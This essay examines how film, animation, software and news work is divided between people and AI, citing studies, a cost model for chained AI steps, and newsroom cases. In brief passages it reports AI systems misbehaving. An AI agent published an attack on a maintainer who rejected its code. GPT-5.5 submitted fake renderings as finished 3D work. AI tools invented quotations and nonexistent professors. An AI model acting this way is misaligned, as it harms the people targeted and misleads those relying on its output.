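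Netflix, WIT Studio and the AI company Rinna used a narrower method for backgrounds in the anime short *The Dog & The Boy* (2022). Layout artists drew line sketches, which were coloured by a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 of the studio's own backgrounds. Artists then retouched the results by hand and placed them behind hand-drawn characters, as Tang and colleagues recount. The film still drew criticism over authorship, the source of the training data and the loss of work for artists.

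Generated characters are harder to keep stable than generated scenery. *Twins Hinahima*, a 2025 series promoted as having "95% AI-assisted cuts", began with 3D movement that an image model converted into drawings. Faces warped and strands of hair drifted. Corridor Digital's 2023 short *Rock, Paper, Scissors* turned filmed actors into cartoon characters. The footage flickered, and the characters did not always match their designs.

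*Explicit Layer Modeling for Video Object Insertion and Video Layer Decomposition* (2026) reports that its model for adding a generated object to a real shot loses fine detail when the object tumbles or spins. A companion model, which separates an object and its effects from the background, has trouble with faint or overlapping effects. Action scenes often include both spinning objects and effects like these.

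### What productions delegated and what they saved

The animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, whose painting style changes with the mood of its heroine, Ada, has one of the best-documented workflows. Director Connie He drew the storyboards, and production designer Yingzong Xin painted the concept art. Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned video and image models on that art. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* explains that early text prompts produced footage that looked like Ada but moved randomly and often bizarrely. So animators made rough versions of the shots with ordinary tools, and the models repainted them in the final style.

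No final shot came from a single generation. The team reviewed shots every day, and artists sometimes painted corrections over a frame. When Ada's hair had the wrong outline in one shot, a researcher marked the area and had the model add a tuft there without changing the rest of the shot. Regenerating the whole shot would have risked changing approved details, though repeated edits can also damage a picture.

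The film isn't evidence that AI saves time or money. One of its makers says in No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* that "the goal was never to save time". San Francisco SIGGRAPH, a local chapter of the computer-graphics association, puts the crew at 45 artists and researchers, far more than an ordinary short could afford. The film does show that animators can keep control of a performance while a model does the painting.

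According to Cartoon Brew, Animaj says its models can cut production time by 85%, with animators refining the final look. Its published test covered only in-betweening. Raël and colleagues gave two professional animators from another studio finished key poses for 70.2 seconds of animation. Making the in-betweens by hand took 289 minutes, while correcting the model's in-betweens took 83 minutes, a cut of 71%.

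The saving is large, and it is more credible because it includes the correction time. But two animators are too few to show how much the saving varies from person to person, and the test didn't include making the key poses. The 85% cut in the whole production is a company claim, and a 71% cut in one step can't produce it unless other steps shrink even more. Animaj does have a tool that turns a storyboard drawing into a 3D key pose, which might account for some of the difference.

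In 2026 Animaj and Disney Jr. released *Ozzy Fox*, a preschool series on YouTube. Animaj's *Behind Ozzy Fox* describes a workflow close to the second view's ideal. Directors approve an animatic, a rough moving version of the storyboard. Animators then define the key poses, acting and timing, an AI model generates the frames in between, and an artist reviews and approves every frame. Animaj doesn't report how much time this saved on the series, and the claim that an artist checks every frame is the company's own.

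Netflix's best-known example is a collapsing building in *The Eternaut*. According to The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene*, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional methods, which would have been too expensive. If the production could not have afforded the shot without AI, then AI saved no actual labour on it, and the tenfold figure compares the work with a version that nobody made. eWeek notes that Sarandos was speaking to financial analysts, who had reason to welcome a large number. The team also used virtual production tools, which may have contributed to the speed.

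Forecasts vary just as much as these claims. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* reported that studio executives expected efficiency gains of up to 80 to 90% in effects and 3D modelling. A few months later, in 2026, McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* found that the leaders it interviewed saw potential for gains of 5 to 10% in specific uses that year. The two figures cover different work and different periods, so both could be right. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing a single task with a working production. The leaders interviewed for the second report added that AI output often falls short of premium standards, so someone has to fix it or throw it away.

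### AnimAgents and the clerical side of creative work

Under the second view, people keep control of story and design, but that work involves a lot of record-keeping. Teams have to track which version of a character the director approved and whether the storyboard still matches the script. For *AnimAgents*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 professional animators and directors, who complained that AI tools made this harder by producing large amounts of material that drifted from the original story.

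The researchers built a system in which one AI agent acts as project manager and assigns tasks to four others, which handle ideas, scripts, character and set design, and finished artwork. The manager agent passes on approved decisions from earlier stages and checks new work against them. Each stage has its own board, where users can compare versions and select a single element to revise.

Sixteen professional creators then developed one short film concept with AnimAgents and another with a single AI agent that used the same language and image models. Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, and the researchers varied which system came first. Participants rated AnimAgents higher for coordination and for consistency between stages, and they finished about 13% faster with it. Requests to revise existing work made up 30% of their messages with AnimAgents, compared with 40% with the single agent,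 while instructions about how the work should proceed made up 22%, compared with about 10%. People directed more and corrected less, which looks like what supporters of the second view want.

Two important ratings did not improve significantly: whether users felt in full creative control, and whether the system helped them settle on a useful direction. The ratings came from the users themselves, and five of the 16 users had taken part in the interviews that shaped the system. No outside expert judged the films.

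A week-long trial with four creators showed more clearly where the system helped. A director making a one-minute laptop advertisement produced several storyboard versions in a day instead of a week. Another, working on an original series, liked the project management but found that the story outlines lacked believable causes for what the characters did, and the images rarely met her studio's standards. The system also made clerical mistakes. When a user changed a character design late in the process, it did not update earlier story decisions, so the user had to update them by hand.

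### When a mechanical step carries a creative decision

In-betweening involves a lot of acting, though it is supposedly a mechanical step. Raël and colleagues call it one of the "most artistically demanding" stages of 3D animation. The frames between the key poses determine how a character performs an action, including how heavy the character seems and whether it hesitates. In Animaj's own example, Ozzy's ears should drop half a second before he speaks, because that is how a five-year-old reads a feeling.

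The researchers' main score can miss timing errors. Before measuring the error, they shift each stretch of predicted movement forwards or backwards in time to find the best match, since an animator can easily fix a small delay. A scene in which every pose arrives a few frames late could therefore get a perfect score. They also report a measure of overall rhythm, and the animators in the timed test corrected the timing themselves. But a studio that relied on the main score alone could fail to notice that a joke comes too late.

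In an interview published by Animaj (2026), Raël says that in-betweening carries a character's "style and identity" and that the model removes much of the repetitive work. Both can be true. Pocoyo's animators have already decided many times how he jumps, so most new jumps repeat an earlier decision. When he reacts to something new to him, there may be no earlier decision to repeat. Whether an in-between is mechanical depends on how much it resembles earlier work, which can vary within a scene.

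Animaj trains a separate model for each character, because each has its own controls and its own way of moving. The researchers' model for a second character captured the general style and typical poses, but it could fail at effects such as follow-through, where loose parts keep moving after the body stops. A new character like Ozzy has no back catalogue, so people presumably have to make many of the decisions themselves before a model can repeat them.

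Backgrounds involve decisions too. If a model paints each view of a kitchen separately, every picture may look good while the window moves from one wall to another. The layout sketches for *The Dog & The Boy* prevented some of this, because a person had already decided where things were. *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* is the hardest case for this view. Models did the painting, which the film uses to express Ada's feelings, and people kept control of the movement. Supporters could reply that Xin's concept art had already fixed the look. That is a fair defence, but it means the painting counts as mechanical only because of the work done before it.

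The rule would be more workable if it let AI carry out a decision once a person has specified it in enough detail to check the result. A matte for a hard-edged car would then qualify, but one for a beard might not. This version relies less on whether a step is "mechanical" and is closer to the third view, in which delegation depends on how much work a step takes to check and whether AI also does the neighbouring steps.

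### How juniors learn to judge

Junior artists have traditionally learned the fundamentals through repetitive early production tasks, which are among the easiest to automate. Luminate warns that losing these junior jobs could weaken the training of future animators. Its conclusions about AI are based on more than 30 interviews with studios, unions and AI companies between March and July 2025, so they reflect what people in the industry expect, not a count of jobs lost.

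A studio that delegates the mechanical steps risks losing its future reviewers. An animation director can spot a bad in-between partly because they have drawn thousands of them. If nobody draws in-betweens any more, the people approving AI-generated frames in fifteen years may not notice the mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar worry about programming in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

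The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a 17% difference according to the paper. The difference in working time was not statistically significant. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them, which probably taught them how the library fails. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against his employer's commercial interest.

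Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How the participant used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
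| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show the effects of using AI at work for years.

Other experiments had mostly similar short-term results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did better on a task (0.89 against 0.69) but worse on a quiz about it, and the gap remained 48 hours later. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a smaller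 effect with fraction problems. Once the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%.

Evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

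Defenders of delegation can answer that the harm depends on how people use the tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used an ordinary AI tutor scored 17% lower than students who had worked without AI. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that the evidence does not show whether AI helps or harms skill formation in the population as a whole.

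None of these experiments tested animators, but they suggest a way to organise the work. A junior who corrects a model's in-betweens by hand and has to explain what was wrong with them is still practising judgement. One who keeps regenerating them until the movement looks acceptable is closer to the programmers who repeatedly had AI fix their code and learned least. Delegation can also help beginners attempt work they otherwise wouldn't. The two freelancers in the AnimAgents trial used it for scripting and storyboarding, which they normally rushed or skipped.

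The reply applies only to juniors who keep their jobs. In Animaj's test, 83 minutes of correction replaced 289 minutes of in-betweening, so a studio making the same amount of animation would need less than a third of the hours for that step. It may save the most money by giving those hours to senior animators, who will probably spot the faults faster. Juniors would then lose both the drawing and the correcting.

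## Third view: delegate what is cheap to check

People who hold the third view delegate a step, whether mechanical or creative, if checking the AI's output takes less time than doing the work. A comedy writer may need an hour to think of a joke but only seconds to tell whether one is funny, so under this rule AI could suggest jokes. The view is common in software, where an automated test can show within seconds whether code works, and among economists, who tend to compare the cost of using AI with the cost of the labour it replaces.

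Demirer and colleagues state this view most precisely, with a model for finding the cheapest way to divide a series of steps between people and AI.

### The rule for one step

The rule needs three numbers. The time a person takes to do the step by hand is t_M, the checking cost of one AI attempt is t_A, and the success rate is q. A worker who rejects a faulty output asks the AI to try again. With q = 0.5 an acceptable output takes two attempts on average, and in general it takes 1/q. Each attempt costs t_A, so the worker saves time by delegating when

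t_A / q < t_M

Rearranging this shows that delegation saves time only when q exceeds t_A / t_M. Suppose the detour map in the bridge story takes a developer 60 minutes to write, and each AI attempt takes 6 minutes to request and test. The AI then has to succeed more than 10% of the time. A tool that succeeds 20% of the time would need five attempts on average, which take 30 minutes and save half the developer's hour. A photo caption that takes 4 minutes to write and 3 to check against the photographer's notes needs a success rate above 75%. Someone following the rule might delegate the map but not the caption, even if the AI wrote captions far more reliably than code.

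When nobody on the team could do the step by hand, t_M is practically unlimited, so delegation looks worthwhile at any success rate. This is common. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 331 Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% of the answers described work that had been beyond their reach or impractical. The researchers warn that AI can supply a skill faster than it can judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developer. But someone who can't write a piece of code may also take much longer to check it, or may not be able to check it at all.

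### The rule for a chain

In an AI chain, the checking cost of every step but the last disappears, while the success rates multiply. For a chain of n steps, the expected cost is

t_A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Demirer and colleagues work through an example with three unnamed steps. Their figures would fit the bridge story if the steps were transcribing the interview, choosing quotations and drafting the text, and the times were in minutes.

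| Step | By hand (t_M) | One check (t_A) | Success rate (q) | Expected cost with AI (t_A / q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Choosing quotations | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Drafting | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the reporter judges each task separately, only drafting should go to AI. Checking a transcript against the tape takes as long as typing it, and the AI chooses quotations badly. But the reporter has other options.

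| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 25 + 6 + 8 | 39 |
| AI drafts, the reporter does the rest | 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 | 35.4 |
| AI chooses quotations and drafts in one chain | 25 + 4/(0.3 × 0.9) | 39.8 |
| AI transcribes and chooses quotations in one chain, then drafts separately | 3.5/(0.95 × 0.3) + 4/0.9 | 16.7 |
| AI does all three in one chain | 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) | 15.6 |

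The full chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the reporter reads roughly four drafts at 4 minutes each. That still takes less than half as long as delegating only the drafting.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the transcript, which nobody types or checks. The slogan "delegate what is cheap to check" therefore fits single steps better than chains. Under the chain rule, a reporter delegates a step that takes a lot of work to check, because a later step is easy to check.

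Whether to delegate choosing quotations depends on which neighbouring steps the AI can do in the same chain. On its own, the step is worth delegating only if the AI succeeds more than 58% of the time. If it can share a chain with drafting, the threshold falls to about 43%. If transcription can join too, the threshold is about 12%, because a chain that includes the quotations saves the reporter 25 minutes of listening to the tape. The lowest-cost plan gives this step to the AI even though a person is better at it, whereas economists usually expect each job to go to whoever does it at the lowest cost.

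A studio could apply the method to a longer pipeline without trying every combination by finding the cheapest way to complete the first step, then the first two, then the first three, reusing the earlier answers. Demirer and colleagues show that this always finds the cheapest plan, and that doubling the number of steps only about quadruples the amount of calculation. Measuring t_M, t_A and q for each step would be much harder than the calculation.

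### Clustered and scattered steps

The best way to handle a set of steps can depend on their order. Another of the researchers' examples has two hard steps, each with the same figures as choosing quotations, and two easier steps, each of which takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, with an AI success rate of 0.7. On its own, an easier step takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI, slightly longer than by hand.

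If the steps alternate (easier, hard, easier, hard), every chain includes a hard step, whose low success rate makes the chain too slow. The fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps come first, one check covers both. They then take 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues measure this effect with a *fragmentation index*. Suppose that one check takes the same time at every step, that this time is the unit, and that no step is faster by hand than one check. Then

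index = sum of (1 − q) × (the smaller of t_M and 1/q) + sum of q − sum of (q × the previous step's q)

The first sum is the expected cost of the steps where the AI's first attempt fails, each done in the cheaper way. The other two sums together give the expected number of unbroken runs of successful steps, each of which needs one check. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It is 0.54 for success rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and 1.03 for 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, so putting the reliable steps together saves about half a check. The researchers prove that, under these conditions, the index lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest possible cost. These bounds are too loose for budgeting, but the index can help compare two versions of one workflow.

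Producers can rarely reorder the steps in a creative pipeline, since a drawing must exist before anyone can colour it. But they can choose where people intervene, and a person who checks or redoes work between two AI steps splits the AI chain. In cel animation, clean-up, in-betweening and colouring come close together, so they could form one chain. A studio trying to minimise costs would be tempted to drop the inspections between them.

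As AI improves, the best plan also changes in jumps. Suppose the only tasks are the quotations and the drafting, and one measure of AI quality determines the success rate of both. As quality rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the fastest plan is to delegate only the drafting, and the time it takes falls from 11 minutes to 10.4. Just above 0.92, chaining the two tasks becomes faster, and by 0.95 the time is down to 7.4 minutes. A studio that tried AI last year and saved almost nothing may therefore save much more with a slightly better model, provided it is willing to reorganise the work.

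### What the model takes for granted

The model's most important assumption is that the final check never misses an error. In the example, the reporter would have to spot a wrong "fifty" in 4 minutes from the draft alone, and the formula leaves out the consequences of any errors the reporter misses.

In the model, the last check also takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues note that they could add a fixed checking time for every extra step, and that chains would still save time as long as this was less than the time needed to do the step separately. But replaying the tape to confirm the quotations in a finished draft might take nearly as long as checking the whole transcript, and the chain would then lose most of its advantage.

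The model treats each AI attempt as costing the firm only the worker's time, on the grounds that firms pay AI providers a fixed subscription. This assumption fits short texts better than long agent runs or generated video. The basic version also counts every minute of labour equally, although an animation director is paid more per minute than an in-betweener. In the longer-term version, wages depend on the skills a job requires, and an automated step requires no skill from anyone. This fits editing poorly, because an editor judging a finished story uses knowledge of how interviews and quotations go wrong.

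Finally, this view assumes that the steps follow a fixed order and that every output is either right or wrong. But a director may dislike a correct shot, or change the storyboard after seeing it, and each change of mind also means more checking.

### Tests on existing work

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI in the way the model predicts. They used a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into tasks, and a set of 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in working order. They identified the steps AI performs using a dataset from Anthropic that matches millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to occupational tasks.

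| Prediction | Occupations, with tasks ordered by a language model | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI sit next to each other | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 when the researchers shuffled the steps |
| AI more often does a step if it does the step next to it | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 after accounting for the kind of work | Too few comparable steps to test |
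| Workflows with scattered AI-suitable steps use less AI | No detectable effect | An effect of moderate size |

The results are mostly in the predicted direction, but the effects are small. A run of 1.16 steps means most AI steps still stand alone. The researchers tried eleven settings for how strictly to match business steps to occupational tasks. The effect of scattering was negative at all of them, but its size varied almost sixfold.

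Another weakness is that a language model, GPT-5-mini, ordered the occupational tasks. It might have grouped tasks by subject, and tasks on the same subject are often equally suitable for AI, so the clusters could come from the ordering and not from the work. To test the model, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes and had it restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the entire sequence for 24% of the processes.

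They also compared its orderings with the logs of eight real processes, covering more than 215,000 cases. Across all pairs of activities, it was right 79% of the time. It ordered 96% of pairs correctly for traffic fines but 49% for domestic travel claims, where it mistook "Request Payment", which the finance system issues near the end, for the employee's opening request. These checks make it unlikely that the occupational results are entirely artefacts, but the small effects on neighbouring steps depend on an ordering that often gets neighbouring steps wrong.

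The data also can't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, so three AI steps in a row could be three augmented steps, each checked by a person. The tests therefore support the idea that AI use clusters, but they provide little evidence about whether workers skip checks to save time.

### Success rates on paid projects

The best evidence on q for whole creative projects comes from freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from fields such as game development, product design, architecture, animation and audio production. They gave AI agents the client's brief and input files for each project. Three evaluators then judged, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's finished work on the same project.

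In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators rated 46% of AI deliverables poor in quality, 36% incomplete, 18% corrupted and 15% inconsistent, and a deliverable could have several of these faults. Anyone would spot at once that one agent had delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, but it takes more care to notice that a house changed its appearance between 3D views. The successes were mostly in creative work, including making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and producing advertisements and logos.

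The rate then rose quickly. 徐 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Part of the improvement came from the software around the model, in which a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

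These projects look ideal for delegation under the third view. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, while the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. At those times, delegation breaks even at a success rate of only 1.7%, so the rule would have favoured delegating even to Manus.

That conclusion depends on what the client does after a failure. Under the rule with retries, a 2.5% success rate means success after about 40 attempts. But an agent that can't animate a scene on the first attempt will probably fail on the fortieth too. The 2.5% is better understood as the share of projects the agent could do at all. More realistically, the client tries the agent once and hires a professional if it fails, for an expected total of t_A + (1 − q) × t_M. The break-even rate is the same, but the saving is much smaller.

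| Success rate | Retry until a deliverable passes | Try once, then hire a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 7.6 hours | 11.4 hours |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 0.5 hours | 6.9 hours |

Under the realistic plan, a client saved almost no working time in 2025 and about 40% by late 2026. These figures probably overstate the savings, because the evaluators had the professional's finished work beside them, which a real client would not have. Mazeika and colleagues also expect judgments to become harder as AI deliverables get more complex. Some checks were already difficult. In a 3D modelling project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, and only someone who opened the 3D model could discover this. AI graders overrated some AI models' work by 2.5 to 3 times, so people still do the judging.

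The AI's running costs matter as well. Testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while the median freelancer fee was $200. If a failed attempt reaches that limit, the client has spent $150 and still has to pay a professional.

The projects left out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, so the 41.3% doesn't apply to a reporter's or a director's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

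Success rates are much higher for short, self-contained tasks. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI output with that of experienced professionals in occupations that include editors, journalists and software developers. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as showing near-parity with people on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The two benchmarks are compatible because a project succeeds only if every step does. If a project had ten equally difficult steps, a project success rate of 2.5% would imply about 69% for each step, and 41.3% would imply about 92%.

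### More code, few more releases

Software is an example of what happens when one step gets much faster and the steps around it don't. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, and downloads did not rise to match.

These figures are compatible. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast, with the rest unchanged, would produce 30% more releases. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build would then take up most of the remaining time. Some of the extra activity may also be unneeded code or single changes split into several, in which case the time savings would be smaller than the activity suggests.

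In a study reviewed by Choudhuri and colleagues, programmers spent more time verifying the AI's suggestions than on any other activity. Measurements of speed disagree, partly because tasks differ. In one trial, developers finished 55% faster with AI. In another, developers working in their own code repositories took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. A team that estimates t_M and t_A from memory could therefore be wrong about which is larger. It would be safer to base the rule on timings of a few dozen tasks done each way.

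### Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk

A newspaper in Ohio has built its workflow around a similar calculation. Chris Quinn edits the Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com. The paper had earlier adopted AI tools that searched for possible stories, and they found so many that reporters spent more time typing than before. Quinn then advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", and Joshua Newman took the job in January 2026. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), in the magazine Columbia Journalism Review, describes the process:

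1. A reporter gathers the information and sends notes to the desk.
2. Newman has an in-house version of ChatGPT turn the notes into an article.
3. Newman checks the article.
4. The reporter checks it too.

In the model, drafting is an augmented step with two human checks. It becomes part of a chain if the reporter forwards a machine-made meeting transcript without comparing it with the recording. The desk's staff have found that the AI is most likely to make mistakes in quotations. A reporter with good notes can check a quotation quickly, which supports the third view. The support is weaker if the notes are thin, because then only the recording can settle what someone said.

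Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained an extra day a week for reporting in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farmers who feared losing their land to industry. The gain would be a fifth of a five-day week, before subtracting Newman's own hours. The figure is also Atassi's estimate of her own project.

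Critics objected to more than the risk of errors. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, wrote that a newspaper editor who encourages taking writing away from reporters should resign. But Gina Chua, who studies journalism and AI at the City University of New York, thought AI could plausibly write simple stories, especially if a person reviews them before publication. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to recent graduates so they can learn what makes a good story. That would address the worry about juniors losing their training, if judging drafts teaches them what writing drafts used to.

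Quinn has also defended AI by arguing that some work would not exist without it. Poynter reported that he answered criticism of the paper's AI-made videos by saying the newsroom lacked the resources to make them any other way. When a newsroom can't afford a manual version, t_M has no upper limit and almost any video passes the formula's test. The formula also leaves out the downside of omitting an AI label, which neither of the two videos Poynter examined carried.

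The articles are also labeled inconsistently. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) found articles that paired a reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the paper's owner. Below them was a note that AI had helped and staff had reviewed the result. But according to CJR, the desk shared the byline only when the reporter had done little, such as forwarding a press release. If a reporter supplied full notes, the AI-drafted story carried only the reporter's name. Quinn compared this to using Microsoft Excel, which no newspaper discloses.

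In February, Atassi said that no AI error had reached publication. In September, Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. According to Tobitt, she wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it". The site removed her name, added a note that the byline had appeared in error, and credited the story to its Express Desk.

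The correction doesn't establish whether a person or a program added the name, so the case isn't clear evidence of an AI mistake. It does expose a weakness in the process, which relies on the reporter's own reading as one of its two checks. The reporter named in the byline can't have done that check here. An editor comparing the quotations with the notes would not have noticed the error, because it was in the byline and could be found only by checking a record of who had worked on the story.

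## Do errors stay where they are made?

Each of the three views assumes something about how errors spread. People who delegate mechanical steps one at a time assume that an error stays in its step until a person checks that step. People who delegate a long chain of steps accept that errors will move along it, but assume that whoever reads the final output can still see them. People who allow AI in research but keep it out of the finished work must assume that its research errors stay out of the finished work too.

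An error stays where it is made if it stops the next step from working, or if the next step doesn't use the faulty output. If AI leaves a bracket out of the map code in the bridge story, the program won't run, so nobody can build the next step on it. The wrong closure time can spread to later steps, because "fifty weeks" is as easy to quote, draft and lay out as "fifteen weeks".

### Three false quotations

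On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python library. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent had then published an attack on him. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, already had a draft and wanted to add material from a new post on Shambaugh's blog. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints his account of what happened next:

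1. Edwards tried an experimental AI tool for copying out useful passages word for word. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment.
2. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words.
3. The paraphrase went into his outline notes.
4. He moved it from the notes into the draft as a quotation, without checking it against the blog.
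5. His co-author trusted the quotations, and the story went out.

Edwards was working from bed with a fever. He says he and his co-author wrote the article themselves, so ChatGPT's words reached readers through research rather than drafting. The blog post was only a couple of pages long, so checking the quotations against it would have taken minutes.

In one of the false quotations, Shambaugh appears to warn that inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh replied that he had never written the sentence and that it was now part of the public record itself. He guessed that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks automated readers, and had invented plausible quotations instead. Edwards, however, says he gave ChatGPT the text. Either process could have produced the same sentence, and a reader of the article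 could not tell which step had gone wrong. The site's editor-in-chief apologised in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which replaced the story two days after publication. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars Technica later fired Edwards.

In the Danish case, the newspaper Berlingske published an article in May 2026 on whether Denmark should protect its drinking water by purifying it or by banning pesticides. According to Tobitt, someone used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the material the tool received did not include that article. A conventional program that can't find its input usually stops with an error message, but this tool returned a finished passage that included three professors.

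Reporters at Information, another Danish newspaper, could not find two of the professors. The third existed, but he worked at a different university from the one in the article and had never spoken to Berlingske, according to *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) in B.T., which belongs to the same company as Berlingske. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations. One of the corrected quotations came from a report in which Denmark's economic advisers wrote that purification would have to become very cheap to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty about both estimates". The printed version left out the uncertainty. Ricardo Hausmann's tariff column could have lost the qualifier "to a first approximation" in the same way.

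*Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that the tool was Berlingske's own and that the journalist had used it against the paper's guidelines. Berlingske suspended the journalist and had an outside consultant check the rest of the journalist's articles since January. The consultant found no other such errors, and the journalist returned to work in June. This suggests a single accident with an input, not a habit. Politiken, another Danish newspaper, had a similar accident in May 2025. Staff made a fact box about an author with an open AI tool instead of the in-house tool that draws on the paper's archive, and the box contained false claims about the author's prizes and books.

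In April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as telling "turncoats" who had switched parties to resign that night and stand in a by-election. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later, and said the words were an AI-generated summary of his views "that AI rendered as a quotation". Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats". He had said that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The summary turned his proposal for a new power for voters into a demand on individual politicians. The article also dated the speech to March instead of April.

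All three newsrooms eventually learned of their errors, so these cases can't show how many similar errors went unnoticed. Quotations from living people who can object are probably among the easiest errors to catch. A count does exist for one writer, Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who blogged about journalism. He used three chatbots to summarise reports and then wrote from the summaries. A Dutch journalist found quotations he could not verify in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, or 28%. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted. Vandermeersch says he noticed invented quotations in two of his articles late in 2025 and did not correct them. The 28% reflects one person's habits, but it shows how often false quotations can appear when a writer regularly works from AI summaries.

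### How a text loses its origin

The sentence about the public record became more believable at each step on its way into print, although nobody checked it. In the ChatGPT window, anyone could see that ChatGPT had written it. In Edwards's notes, it could easily pass for a phrase copied from the blog. In the draft, it was in quotation marks, which readers take to mean the speaker's exact words. His co-author then had a quotation from a colleague he trusted, and readers had one from a site they trusted.

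This loss of *provenance*, the record of where something came from, also explains why a late check can fail. In a finished draft, a false quotation can look the same as a true one. To catch it, the editor would have to know which sentences had passed through a chatbot, or check every sentence against its source. In the Poilievre case, the AI itself seems to have added the quotation marks, so even a careful reporter who copied the output exactly would have copied a false claim about where the words came from.

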